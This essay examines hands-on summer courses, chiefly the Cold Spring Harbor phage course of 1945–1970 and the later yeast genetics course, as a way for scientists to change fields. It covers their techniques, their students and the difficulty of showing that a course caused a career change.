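# Hands-on summer courses and schools as a way for scientists to change fields

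## What these courses are and what has to be shown about them

A hands-on summer course is a short, intensive course in which scientists learn the methods of an unfamiliar field by using them. The best-known example began in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, a biology laboratory on Long Island, New York. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, taught visitors there to experiment on bacteriophages ("phages"), the viruses that infect bacteria. The course ran every year for 26 years, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993). *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor* reports that the laboratory now offers 30 advanced courses. People in computing, physics, the study of complex systems and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have also run short courses, some with laboratory or computer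 work and some with only lectures.

These courses have a reputation for getting scientists to change fields. It is hard to show that the courses cause the change, because people who spend a summer learning a new field have often already started to move away from their old one.

Seymour Benzer was a physicist when he took the phage course in the summer of 1948. He had finished his doctorate at Purdue University the year before, after wartime work on germanium crystals for radar, and Purdue had made him an assistant professor. In 1990 he told Heidi Aspaturian, in *Seymour Benzer Oral History Interview*, that his lab partner, Peggy Lieb, taught him how to hold a pipette, a thin tube for moving small amounts of liquid. He had to keep the cotton plug in one hand and the pipette in the other, and work through a flame so that no stray microbes got into the sample. The DNA Learning Center's *Biography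 27* describes a version of this grip as the most important skill of the course, and one that Benzer struggled with.

The purpose of all this was to count phages. They are too small to see in an ordinary microscope, so phage workers count the damage phages do to bacteria. They dilute a virus sample by a known amount, mix a little with bacteria, and spread the mixture on a solid medium in a dish. The bacteria grow into a cloudy lawn. Wherever a single virus particle has multiplied, it leaves a small clear spot, called a plaque, that is visible to the naked eye. If one millilitre of a millionfold dilution gives 150 plaques, the original sample held about 150 million phages per millilitre. Delbrück first saw plaques when a colleague, Emory Ellis, showed them to him, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Early Days at Caltech* (1993).

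Benzer had read *What Is Life?*, a short book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger about the physical nature of the gene, and he wanted to know how genes copy themselves. Like many people with a doctorate in another subject, he could follow the theory but could not do the simplest experiment. A second degree would have taken years, and joining a biology laboratory would have meant finding someone willing to take on a physicist who had never handled bacteria. The course took three weeks of his summer, and he could keep his job at Purdue. "Three weeks of that, and I was converted," he said. Afterwards he asked his head of department, Karl Lark-Horovitz, to let him try biology, and Lark-Horovitz gave him a year's leave.

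### Three types of course

In a *hands-on course*, students spend days or weeks using a field's methods themselves, under people who use them in research. Examples include the phage course, the later Cold Spring Harbor courses in yeast genetics and gene cloning, the bench courses at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and ARENA, a five-week coding course in AI safety. The schools at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico and at Telluride, Colorado, also count because participants work on projects, though lectures are also important at Santa Fe.

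A *lecture school* is a residential course of similar length, but taught mainly through lectures and discussion, with little or no practical work. Examples are the physics summer schools at Les Houches in the French Alps, Varenna in Italy and Cargèse in Corsica. The Moore School Lectures of 1946, a University of Pennsylvania course on how to build electronic computers, are closest to this type.

A *mentored fellowship* lasts roughly three months, and each participant does a research project under an experienced researcher. MATS and PIBBSS, two AI safety programmes, are examples.

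Real courses do not always fit these definitions. The Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1948) lists fourteen students who did the full phage course that summer. It also mentions two others who attended the discussions and seminars but did no laboratory work, so for them the course was in effect a lecture school. Gunther Stent, a chemist in Benzer's class, stayed until the end of the season to study how antibodies inactivate phages, which made his summer closer to a fellowship. A course at Woods Hole in the early 1960s also mixed instruction from several sciences with bench work. In *One must reconstitute the functions of interest from purified proteins*, a scientist who attended as a chemistry undergraduate describes instructors in biochemistry, physics, genetics, developmental biology and cell biology, and laboratory studies of the physical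 properties of proteins.

The newest of these programmes are in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. They usually use the broader term AI safety, which also covers problems such as deliberate misuse. Few universities offer a degree in alignment, so most newcomers trained in something else. The field needs people who can build and analyse machine-learning systems, but also people who can prove theorems about them, or who have studied how aims and behaviour arise in animals and institutions. A neuroscientist or physicist who wants to enter the field is therefore in roughly Benzer's position, with useful research training but basic methods still to learn.

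### What a course can do for a student

The organisers of the phage course wanted to familiarise scientists with new methods and to stimulate interest in research on bacterial viruses, according to the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1947).

Teaching a technique is the easiest of these to recognise. A student who arrives unable to count plaques can do it by the end. Benzer remembered that Morris Schaeffer, an epidemiologist in the 1948 class, already knew bacteria but not phages. Three weeks could fill that gap for someone in his position.

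A course can also confirm or end a student's interest in a field. Reading about a field gives a poor idea of the daily work, which in phage research included a great deal of repetitive counting. A student who learns during the course that they dislike the work and leaves the field has saved several years, but a tally of people who stayed would count that student as a failure. The National Academy of Sciences memoir reports that at least 30 of the roughly 130 students in the first ten phage courses became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists, and concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed their initial interest.

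Courses also bring students into contact with other scientists. The biologists Salvador Luria and Renato Dulbecco worked at Cold Spring Harbor in the summer of 1948 and gave seminars alongside the course. James Watson, then a graduate student, was there too. Benzer later spent two years in Delbrück's group at Caltech, the California Institute of Technology, where he was again with Stent and Lieb. It would be difficult to say how much of his later career came from the laboratory training and how much from the contacts he made.

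Finally, a course may serve as a credential, giving strangers who read an application some evidence that the applicant is serious and reasonably able. Benzer was a professor and probably had little use for a credential, which matters more to someone with no publications in the new field and no one there to vouch for them. It can help even when the teaching is poor, because an employer can infer from a place on a selective course that the person was chosen from among many applicants.

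These functions are worth separating because some have cheaper substitutes. A conference can introduce people, and a written protocol can pass on part of a technique. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits published laboratory manuals with extending the courses' influence well beyond the students who attended. A course that did only what a manual does would cost more for the same result.

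### Switching fields and borrowing a technique

A *field switch* is a lasting move of a scientist's main research from one field to another. A hospital bacteriologist who learns to count plaques and then goes back to the same patients with one more test has learned a technique but has not changed fields. Such training may be very valuable, and many courses exist mainly to provide it.

Benzer clearly switched fields. Greenspan (2009), in *Seymour Benzer*, writes that he left physics research for good after the course. But he stayed on the physics faculty at Purdue while he worked on phages at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Caltech and the Pasteur Institute in Paris, and he joined Purdue's biology department only later. Anyone who looked him up in a staff directory in 1950 would have counted him as a physicist. A fair test looks at several years of a person's research, because a survey in the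 month after a course will miss most of the relevant evidence.

Benzer later changed fields again, this time without relying on a summer course. In the mid-1960s he became interested in how genes affect behaviour, spent a sabbatical in Roger Sperry's neurobiology laboratory at Caltech, and began experiments on fruit flies that occupied him for decades. By then he was an eminent biologist who could expect a good laboratory to welcome him. He had fewer options as a newly qualified physicist in 1948, and a short course may be most useful to people in that position.

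Attendance alone is weak evidence that a course led a scientist to change fields. The 1947 phage class included the physicist Leo Szilard and a Dr P. Morrison from Cornell University's physics department, almost certainly Philip Morrison, who had worked on the atomic bomb. According to The New York Sun's *Philip Morrison, 89, Atomic Scientist and Writer*, Morrison moved his research from nuclear physics to cosmology. Because he moved to cosmology rather than biology, the phage course is very unlikely to have caused the change.

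### Some terms for weighing the evidence

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that practitioners use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. A baker knows from the feel of the dough when to stop kneading, and a recipe that gives the time in minutes is only a rough replacement. The grip that Lieb taught Benzer is a borderline case, because someone could read the one-sentence description above and still fumble the tube. Scientists have a reason to travel to learn a method that involves a lot of tacit knowledge.

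*Standard material* means the strains, instruments or software that everyone in a field agrees to use so that they can compare results. Until 1944 most phage workers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, and their results did not form a common body of knowledge. Delbrück then persuaded them to concentrate on seven phages that all grow on the same strain of bacteria.

A course's *selection effect* is the part of its graduates' later success that comes from who applied and who got in, and its *training effect* is the part that the course itself caused. For example, a choir that auditions its singers will sound good at the first rehearsal, before the conductor has taught them anything, because of selection. If the conductor's work makes the choir sound better by the tenth rehearsal, that improvement is a training effect.

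To separate the two, we need the *counterfactual*, which is what the same people would have done if they had not attended. If someone takes a pill for a headache and feels better an hour later, the pill worked only if the headache would otherwise have lasted. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pill, so researchers have to estimate it from similar people who took none.

The phage course shows why this is a serious problem. By 1948, 47 people had taken it. Of these, 30 already had doctorates and were active in research, and most of the rest were graduate students. They were likely to do well in science even without the course, and some had very probably come because they already meant to work on phages. A later figure is 30 phage workers and bacterial geneticists among about 130 students, a little under a quarter. The course could have had a strong effect, or it could have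 had a weak one and attracted the right people.

Benzer's own view of what would have happened without the course is debatable. Before he went to Cold Spring Harbor, a colleague had told him about the mapping of genes on chromosomes, and he had gone to Chicago to ask the physiologist Kenneth Cole about nerve impulses. He met Luria by chance, when a friend took him along to dinner during a physics meeting, and Luria suggested the course. Benzer would probably have left physics eventually. But without the three-week phage course, he might have gone to work on nerves in 1948 and left someone else to map the fine structure of a phage gene, the work that made his name. The course may have influenced which part of biology he entered more than whether he entered biology.

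### What to ask of each course

Evaluating any of these courses requires knowing who attended, because professors with secure posts and students looking for their first job will produce different results from the same teaching. It also requires knowing how many applicants the organisers rejected, since those applicants are often the closest thing to a comparison group.

An account of a course should also establish what students did on an ordinary day. "Intensive" can describe ten hours at a bench or ten hours of lectures, and the difference determines whether a student could have picked up any tacit knowledge. The account should then show what students took home, which might be a skill, a manual, a set of virus strains, working code, or just the addresses of a dozen people who would answer a letter. A student whose home laboratory lacks the necessary equipment may lose the skill within a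 year.

Showing what participants did afterwards requires following the whole class for several years. The quality of the evidence varies a great deal, and accounts can get even the simplest facts wrong. Greenspan calls the 1948 course Delbrück's, but the Long Island Biological Association's report from that year names Mark Adams of New York University as the instructor, and Benzer also remembered Adams. Benzer described his classmate Bernard Davis as coming from Harvard, but the class list has him at the US Public Health Service and Cornell's medical school. Neither error is important in itself, but both are typical of accounts that people put together decades later, when they know how things turned out.

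A more serious weakness of memoirs is that colleagues write them about scientists who became famous, which leaves out students who disliked the work and never used phage again. The class lists are better evidence because they date from before anyone knew who would succeed. A proper count would include all fourteen people on the 1948 list and trace the career of Ilda McVeigh of the New York Botanical Garden as carefully as Benzer's.

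## The phage course at Cold Spring Harbor, 1945–1970

Phages suited physicists because they multiply fast and are easy to count. One phage infects a bacterium, and about half an hour later the cell releases some 200 new ones, according to the National Academy of Sciences. A researcher who infects bacteria in the morning can usually count the resulting plaques the next day. Fruit flies, which many geneticists used at the time, need about ten days to produce a new generation.

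Phage work was also cheap, requiring little more than glass dishes, pipettes, broth, agar and an incubator. In its 1946 accounts, the Long Island Biological Association (1946), which ran the laboratory, recorded $330 of income and $122.62 of spending for its "summer course". If that entry covers only the phage course, which seems likely, the association spent about $10 on each of the twelve students. That figure can hardly include the instructor's time or the building.

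Delbrück had a more ambitious reason for choosing phages. He expected biology to reveal new principles as radical as those of quantum mechanics, according to *Delbruck*, a profile in Caltech's magazine Engineering and Science. A virus was a sensible place to look for them, since it is about the simplest thing that reproduces. Delbrück had taken his doctorate in theoretical physics in 1930, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr then drew him towards biology by speculating that aspects of quantum mechanics might apply there.

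Delbrück had very few colleagues in phage research. The field had all but died out by the mid-1930s, as he later wrote in his preface to Adams's *Bacteriophages* (1959). From 1940 he was an instructor in physics at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, where the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary so that he could spend half his time on biology. He had no biology students there and recruited only one person, the geneticist A. H. Doermann, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993). He spent the summer of 1941 at Cold Spring Harbor doing experiments with Luria, a recent refugee from Italy, and went back nearly every year.

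### How the course began

Milislav Demerec, who directed the laboratory from 1941 to 1960, made the course possible. A geneticist, he had switched from fruit flies to bacteria and phages, and he helped others do the same. In its obituary of him, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1966) attributed its growth almost entirely to Demerec and one predecessor, Charles Davenport.

By 1945 phage work interested some biologists, but very few of them knew the techniques well. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) gave this as its reason for offering a short course, and it mailed an outline to prospective students. Applicants had to pass an admission test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, some calculus, and the properties of exponential functions. The test covered no biology, so a physicist could have passed it more easily than many bacteriologists.

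Six people enrolled that summer. Four already had doctorates, including Stuart Mudd, a professor of bacteriology at the University of Pennsylvania, and Rollin Hotchkiss of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research. Two came from the chemistry department of the University of Illinois.

The students did experiments on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and worked out and discussed the results the next day. This schedule suited phage work because dishes from Monday's experiment were ready to count on Tuesday. Each session officially took half a day, but the laboratory warned students to plan no other work for the three weeks. In the first session they grew a stock of phage, measured its concentration, and tried to isolate a new phage from faeces.

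The 1946 course had twelve students, who worked in pairs to save materials. Several were already highly qualified in bacteriological research, so partners taught each other a great deal. The Long Island Biological Association judged their work much better than that of the year before, and Delbrück was able to add more advanced experiments.

One of the twelve was Mark Adams, then an associate professor of bacteriology at New York University. He taught the course with Delbrück the next summer and took over from him in 1948. Adams missed only two summers of teaching before he died in 1956, aged 44. In his time some of the students gave seminars too. Three of the ten speakers in 1948 were members of the class, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1948).

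Adams also wrote the standard account of the field's methods, first published in 1950. Delbrück described citing it as "almost like a ritual invocation", because it spared authors from explaining their procedures.

### Counting phages

All the other experiments depended on the plaque count. A good stock contains too many phages to count directly, so the student dilutes it in steps. Adding 0.1 millilitres of stock to 9.9 millilitres of broth dilutes it a hundredfold. Two more hundredfold steps and one tenfold step bring the total dilution to ten million (10⁷). The student then mixes 0.1 millilitres of the final dilution with bacteria in a little warm, soft agar and pours the mixture over firmer agar in a dish.

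Suppose that 180 plaques appear. They came from a tenth of a millilitre, so a whole millilitre of the final dilution held about 1,800 phages. Multiplying by ten million gives the concentration of the original stock:

180 ÷ 0.1 × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10¹⁰ phages per millilitre

Chance alone makes repeated plaque counts vary by roughly the square root of the count. For 180 plaques that is about 13, or 7%, and for 20 plaques it is more than 20%. On a dish with several thousand, the plaques run together. Part of the skill is guessing a dilution that will give a usable number of plaques.

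The calculation also assumes that every phage makes a plaque, which is often untrue. Delbrück and Ellis had used the statistics of random sampling to estimate the proportion that do. That proportion depends on details a beginner could easily miss. One summer researcher in 1945 found a phage that made no plaques without salt, and none on thinly poured dishes unless the agar contained twice the usual amount of broth.

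Jan Mohr and Sol Goodgal, who took the course in 1949, had similar trouble when they stayed on to look for mutant phages. They reported in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1949) that even small differences in how they prepared the dishes strongly affected the count. They got the best results when they used 1.2 millilitres of very soft agar and left the dishes in place until counting. Even then, counts from duplicate dishes differed several times more than with the ordinary strain of bacteria.

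### The growth curve

The one-step growth experiment, which Ellis and Delbrück had published in 1939, measures how long a phage takes to multiply and how many offspring it produces. The 1945 class did a rough version in the fifth session and a precise one in the seventh. In the eighth, they did a version in which several phages infected each bacterium.

The student mixes phages with bacteria and waits a few minutes for the phages to attach. Next, the student dilutes the mixture heavily so that phages released later rarely meet another bacterium, which limits the experiment to one round of growth. The student then takes a sample every few minutes and counts the plaques it produces.

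At first the plaque count stays level. An infected bacterium that reaches the dish before it bursts makes only one plaque, because all its phages emerge at the same spot. When the bacteria begin to burst in the tube, their phages scatter and each makes its own plaque, so the count climbs steeply. It levels off when the last infected cell has burst. The length of the first level stretch is the *latent period*, and the final count divided by the first is the *burst size*, the average number of phages from each cell.

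The biochemist Seymour Cohen, who took the course in 1946, returned in 1948 and made measurements of this kind with Doermann. At 30°C, their phage had a latent period of about 36 minutes, followed by a rise of about 15 minutes, with a burst size of 105 to 115. A sample that gave 50 plaques after half an hour would therefore have given about 5,500 after an hour. Cohen and Doermann also measured DNA in the infected cells and found that its production began 10 to 12 minutes after infection, before any new phages had appeared.

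The entrance test makes more sense in light of this experiment. Phages attach to bacteria at random, so some cells get several and others none. If there are on average *m* phages for each bacterium, the proportion of bacteria that receive exactly *k* of them is

e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

With one phage for every ten bacteria (*m* = 0.1), about 90% of the cells remain uninfected, and about 5% of the infected ones receive more than one phage. With five phages per bacterium, fewer than 1% remain uninfected. Students needed this calculation to know whether an experiment was measuring the effect of one phage or of several.

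### The fluctuation test

The 1945 outline did not include Luria and Delbrück's most famous experiment, the fluctuation test of 1943, but the students did isolate phage-resistant bacteria, the kind studied in that test. They spread a very large number of bacteria with a great excess of phage. Nearly all the bacteria died, but a few survived and grew into colonies.

There were two possible explanations. Contact with the phage might have made a small proportion of the bacteria adapt, or some might already have been resistant because of a chance mutation. It was difficult to tell which was right, because the only way to find resistant bacteria was to expose them to phage.

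Luria solved this by growing many separate cultures, each from a few sensitive cells, and comparing the numbers of resistant bacteria in them. If contact with phage causes resistance, every culture should contain about the same number, apart from sampling error. If mutation causes it, the numbers should vary widely, because a mutation in the last round of division leaves one or two resistant cells, whereas one ten rounds earlier leaves about a thousand after ten more doublings. For comparison, Luria took repeated samples from a single culture, where the numbers should vary little under either explanation.

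Luria wrote to Delbrück about the idea, and within two weeks Delbrück sent back a complete mathematical theory. The number of resistant bacteria varied far more between cultures than sampling error allowed, so the resistant bacteria must have arisen before they met the phage. This was the first good evidence that bacteria inherit characteristics through genes.

The same experiment can give a mutation rate. If the average number of mutations per culture is *m*, the proportion of cultures with none is e⁻ᵐ. If 6 of 20 cultures contain no resistant bacteria, e⁻ᵐ is 0.3 and *m* is about 1.2. With 100 million cells in each culture, the rate is about 1.2 mutations to resistance per 100 million cells. Students could learn to measure such rates in a separate course on bacterial genetics, which the laboratory started in 1950 (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1951).

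### The phage treaty and the phage meetings

Delbrück's agreement with other phage workers became known as the "phage treaty". It covered seven phages, numbered T1 to T7, that all infect strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Most of the work was on T2 and T4.

The course taught students to tell these phages apart by testing which antibodies inactivated them and which resistant bacteria they could still infect. Joseph Reynolds, one of Delbrück's assistants in 1945, spent part of that summer making bacterial strains for such tests. He exposed strain B to one phage, grew a culture from a survivor, exposed that culture to another phage, and continued until he had a strain that resisted all seven. The strain he had just before the last step resisted every phage except T6, so any of the seven that made plaques on it had to be T6. The test would have been little use to other laboratories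 if each had been working with its own viruses.

The treaty probably also had a drawback. All seven phages normally kill the cells they infect, but many others can lie dormant in a bacterium and pass to its descendants, a state called lysogeny. People who worked only on T1 to T7 had little reason to think about lysogeny. André Lwoff of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, who never took the course, met the phage workers at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and began studying lysogeny in about 1949. By 1951 Adams was lecturing on it to his students.

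Delbrück also organised annual meetings, which gave former students a reason to stay in touch. The first, at Nashville in 1947, drew eight people. The fourth was held at Cold Spring Harbor in 1950, and the meetings stayed there every year until at least 1981, with hundreds of participants by then. According to the online magazine LabLit, people at the 59th still called it the phage meeting, although it was officially a symposium on bacterial genetics.

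The talks at the three-day meeting in August 1951 were about unfinished research. Luria described phages whose ability to grow in particular bacteria changed after they had grown in a different host, and Delbrück and Niccolò Visconti presented a theory of how phages exchange genes inside a cell. The second evening included a beer-and-pizza party. A student from that summer's course, which had ended five weeks earlier, could have followed much of the talks and met most of the people who had written the important papers.

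The 1951 programme does not support the claim in *Engineering and Science* that after 1945 nobody counted as a phage biologist without having taken the course. Of the fourteen people who presented work, only Cohen, Adams and Giuseppe Bertani appear as students on the class lists for 1945 to 1949 and 1951, though the 1950 class might add one or two more. Luria and Alfred Hershey, who shared the 1969 Nobel Prize with Delbrück, had learned phage work before the course existed. James Watson, Luria's graduate student, is not on the 1948 list.

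### Who took the course

Classes were small, growing from 6 students to 12 and then 15, with 14 in both 1948 and 1949. In 1951 there were 16 students, plus three people who attended only the lectures and seminars, and the laboratory did not have room for everyone who wanted to do the experiments. In 26 summers, well over 400 people took the course, many of them from abroad.

The National Academy of Sciences gave a cautious figure of at least 30 recognised phage workers and bacterial geneticists from the first ten courses, but did not name them or define "recognised". In 1958 Delbrück estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world were doing basic research on phage. Even if all 30 had been among them, most of the field would have come from later classes or from outside the course. Delbrück also valued the students who went back to their own subjects, because they could now read phage papers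 critically and connect them with other parts of biology.

Leo Szilard and Aaron Novick took the course in 1947, a year before Benzer and Stent. Szilard had worked on the atomic bomb, and Novick came from the Argonne National Laboratory, a nuclear research centre near Chicago. They stayed on to do their own experiment, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1947). They infected bacteria with ordinary T2 and a mutant of T4, and examined the phages that came out of single cells. Besides the two originals they found mutant T2 and ordinary T4, so the viruses had exchanged a characteristic. Their numbers were too small to show whether a gain by one went with a loss by the other. The two men learned to count plaques and crossed viruses in the same summer, but Szilard had begun to change fields before the course, as he was already a professor of biophysics at the University of Chicago when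 he enrolled.

Szilard soon sent someone else, Gordon Lark, an eighteen-year-old at the University of Chicago who was looking for work. Lark (2015) recalled that Szilard decided over lunch that Lark did not need a job and should spend the summer either on the phage course or at Pacific Grove in California, where the microbiologist Cornelis van Niel taught a summer course. Lark visited Szilard and Novick's laboratory several times, and they settled on Cold Spring Harbor.

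The obvious alternative for a newcomer to microbiology was van Niel's course at the Hopkins Marine Station, Stanford University's laboratory on the Pacific coast. It covered bacteria in general, so a student would have seen a wider range of organisms there than at Cold Spring Harbor, where the phage course taught a few measurements on a handful of viruses. A scientist could train at both places. Wolf Vishniac, a graduate student at the Hopkins Marine Station, was in the 1947 phage class with Szilard.

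Lark could not afford the course, so he wrote to Demerec to apply and to ask for work that would cover his tuition and living costs. Demerec had no jobs but passed the letter to Adams, who accepted him. Lark paid his way by washing dishes for the course, and the 1949 class list includes "Mr. G. Lark, University of Chicago". The course is more likely to have changed Lark's direction than Szilard's, because by his own account Lark had an education but no focus. But he had Szilard and Novick to advise him, and they might well have found him another way into biology.

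Bertani was in the same class as Lark, but he and two other members already worked at Cold Spring Harbor, in the Carnegie Institution's genetics department, so the course trained them for jobs they already had. Two years later Bertani reported to the phage meeting on a strain of *E. coli* that carried at least three dormant phages, a subject well outside the treaty.

### How much the physicists mattered

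The founders of molecular biology gave physicists much of the credit for the field. Luria wrote that "the physicist Max Delbruck, more than anyone else" had guided his colleagues. Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* spread a model of the gene that Delbrück and two colleagues had published in 1935, and Benzer had read the book before he took the course. Pnina Abir-Am and other historians of science think such accounts inflate the physicists' role. Participants wrote many of the accounts, including a volume of essays for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday in 1966.

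The early class lists give the historians some support. Of the 61 students in the first five years, only two, Philip Morrison and Benzer, are listed with a physics department. This certainly undercounts the physicists, because many entries give no department and others, such as Szilard's, list physicists under different labels. But biochemists and bacteriologists were much more common, and a bacteriologist taught the course for most of its first twelve years.

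The physicists did not supply all the important ideas. Luria came up with the fluctuation test, and he said the talk at the dinner where he first met Delbrück was "mostly about theoretical physics, and mostly above my head". According to *Deep Reads*, an essay on books about the history of molecular genetics, the biologist Max Perutz thought that nothing true in Schrödinger's book was original and that most of its new claims were already known to be false. Delbrück never found the new principles he had hoped for, and conventional processes turned out to explain how genes work.

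However, the National Academy of Sciences' *Return to Caltech* (1993) reports that until 1953 about as many recruits to phage research came from the physical sciences as from biology. The physical sciences include chemistry, which explains part of the difference between this account and the class lists. Some physicists also skipped the course. Jean Weigle, who headed the physics institute at the University of Geneva, learned phage work in Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech.

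The number of physicists who attended may be a poor measure of how much physics influenced the course, because Delbrück, a physicist himself, shaped it however many others came. He set the mathematical test, gave half the timetable to working out results, and persuaded a scattered group of researchers to measure the same things in the same way. Even a class of bacteriologists could learn from him to think about infection in terms of probabilities. The case for the influence of physicists as a group is weaker, and Schrödinger's book probably did more to attract people to the subject than to solve any of its problems.

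### Watson's doubts in 1968

Watson became director of the laboratory in 1968 and wrote in its *Annual Report 1968* that many distinguished researchers had taken its summer courses before making their famous discoveries. He believed that they had often learned there what was important to work on. He also thought that the courses needed both exciting teachers and bright students, and that each helped to attract the other, so it is unclear how much of the students' later success came from the teaching.

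He was "very concerned" about whether the current courses were still worthwhile or whether the laboratory should try something more adventurous. Cold Spring Harbor had done well by anticipating where biology was going, and phage genetics was no longer new. He was excited by questions about animal cells, such as how a virus turns a normal cell into a cancerous one, and expected answers to some of them within a few years.

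Watson suspected that the phage and bacterial genetics courses were still highly valuable, and he saw no decline in the students or in the problems they worked on, so he kept both. He put the new effort into the laboratory's single course on cell culture and viruses, which would become three courses the following summer, on animal cell culture, animal viruses and tumour viruses. These would be taught in a newly renovated laboratory. The phage course stayed in its old building and ran for two more summers.

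## Yeast genetics and gene cloning courses at Cold Spring Harbor

In about 1970, as the phage course was coming to an end, Fred Sherman and Gerald Fink began teaching yeast genetics at Cold Spring Harbor. Baker's yeast (*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*) is single-celled, like bacteria, but it is a eukaryote, so it keeps its chromosomes in a nucleus, as plants and animals do. Sherman worked at the University of Rochester, and Fink at Cornell University and later at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They taught the course for 17 summers, according to *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Sherman (Liebman and Haber, 2013).

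### Why phage workers took up yeast

Many biologists who had trained on bacteria and phages wanted to know whether their findings held for animals and people, but animal cells were slow and expensive to work with. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1971* (1971), Watson estimated that an experiment on mammalian cells usually took ten times longer than one on bacteria and cost correspondingly more. Equipping even a minimal laboratory could easily cost over $100,000. He thought that groups of 10 to 50 scientists would make most of the progress, which was discouraging for anyone hoping to set up a small laboratory.

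Yeast was much closer to what phage workers already knew. It is cheap to grow and can double every 90 to 100 minutes, according to *Chemical Genetics*, a review of yeast's use in drug research. *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes, but yeast still forms colonies on a dish in two or three days, so phage workers could use their existing skills in diluting, spreading and counting. Yeast has about 12.1 million base pairs of DNA, less than three times as many as *E. coli*, while the human genome is about 650 times the size of *E. coli*'s.

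Yeast can also grow with either one set of chromosomes (haploid) or two (diploid). In a haploid cell, a faulty gene shows its effect at once because there is no second copy to make up for it. Diploids can show whether two mutants have faults in the same gene. Suppose neither mutant can make the amino acid histidine. The student crosses them and tries to grow the diploid without histidine. If it grows, the faults are probably in different genes, and each parent has supplied the working copy that the other lacked. Benzer had used much the same test on phages.

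Sherman's own research resembled phage genetics in style. Long before anyone could sequence DNA, he worked out the sequence at the start of a yeast gene by collecting mutants and examining the proteins they made. Liebman and Haber credit this work with establishing that eukaryotes use essentially the same genetic code as *E. coli* and its phages.

David Botstein was one of the phage researchers who moved to yeast. He co-authored several talks on the phage P22 at the laboratory's 1971 phage meeting and later became a leading yeast geneticist.

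### Dissecting a tetrad

The characteristic skill of yeast genetics is tetrad dissection. The student crosses two haploid strains and starves the resulting diploids of nitrogen. The starved cells go through meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes, and each makes four haploid spores, called a *tetrad*, inside a small sac, or *ascus*. Together the four spores show how a single cell distributed its genes.

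Øjvind Winge and Otto Laustsen developed the first form of tetrad analysis at the Carlsberg Laboratory in Copenhagen in the 1930s. They separated the four spores of each ascus and grew each one on its own, according to *Drawing on the Past to Shape the Future of Synthetic Yeast Research*. Separating the spores is difficult because they are only a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

The student first weakens the wall of the ascus with an enzyme. Yeast workers originally used digestive juice from snails. If the treatment is too short, the spores stay stuck together, but if it is too long, they drift apart before the student can tell which belong together.

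The student then spreads the treated asci along one edge of a thin layer of agar and places the agar upside down on a microscope. The student uses a lever to move a fine glass needle that points up at the agar from below. After finding a cluster of four spores, the student raises the needle until the film of water on the agar just wets its tip, then lowers it with the cluster attached.

Next, the student moves to a clean part of the agar, sets the cluster down and taps the microscope lightly to separate the spores. The student then picks up three of them and sets them down one at a time, a few millimetres apart, until all four are in a line. The next tetrad goes in the next line.

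The hardest part is judging when the needle has touched the agar. The student cannot feel the contact and has to recognise a slight change in the light around the tip. Pushing further digs a hole, and the spores may disappear into it. An instructor at the next microscope can point out the right moment, which is difficult to describe in writing.

Each spore grows into a colony in two or three days. If the parents differed in one gene, two of the four colonies should carry each version. Occasionally the ratio is three to one, because one copy of the gene has overwritten part of the other during meiosis. This is called gene conversion, and Sherman studied it. A student who accidentally picks up a spore from a neighbouring ascus can get the same ratio and may mistake the error for gene conversion.

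Tetrads can also measure the distance between two genes on a chromosome. If the parents are *AB* and *ab*, there are three possible kinds of tetrad:

| Kind of tetrad | Spores |
|---|---|
| Parental ditype | two *AB*, two *ab* |
| Nonparental ditype | two *Ab*, two *aB* |
| Tetratype | one each of *AB*, *ab*, *Ab* and *aB* |

When the genes are on different chromosomes, the two ditypes are about equally common. When the genes are close together, parental ditypes are much more common. If *T* is the number of tetratypes and *N* the number of nonparental ditypes, then for genes that are fairly close together the distance in map units is

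50 × (*T* + 6*N*) ÷ total number of tetrads

Suppose a student dissects 100 tetrads and finds 70 parental ditypes, 28 tetratypes and 2 nonparental ditypes. The distance between the two genes is 50 × (28 + 12) ÷ 100, or 20 map units.

The factor of six corrects for double crossovers, in which chromosomes exchange pieces twice between the genes. Only about a quarter of these produce a nonparental ditype, so two such tetrads suggest about eight double crossovers, or 16 exchanges. About four of the eight would look like tetratypes, which leaves 24 tetratypes from single exchanges, for a total of 40 exchanges in 100 tetrads. Each exchange recombines half of the four spores, so the map distance is 20. If the student had mixed the spores together and counted the recombinant ones, the answer would have been 16.

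### What else the yeast course taught

In the late 1970s yeast researchers gained a second important technique, transformation, which puts chosen DNA into a cell. The American Society of Plant Biologists (ASPB 2022) credits Fink with discoveries that made this possible in yeast. In an early version, the experimenter removed the cell walls from yeast that could not make the amino acid leucine, then added DNA carrying a working copy of the missing gene. Only cells that had taken up the DNA could grow on a dish without leucine.

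DNA introduced into yeast often inserts itself at the matching place on a chromosome, so a student can replace a gene with an altered version and see what changes. The older approach was to make mutations at random and then look for the gene responsible.

Later versions of the course kept both techniques. According to an announcement on HUM-MOLGEN, a website for human geneticists, students in the 2010 course would isolate mutants, analyse tetrads, transform yeast and replace genes. That course ran from July 27 to August 16. In the mid-2010s the course had about 16 students, and working days lasted up to 16 hours.

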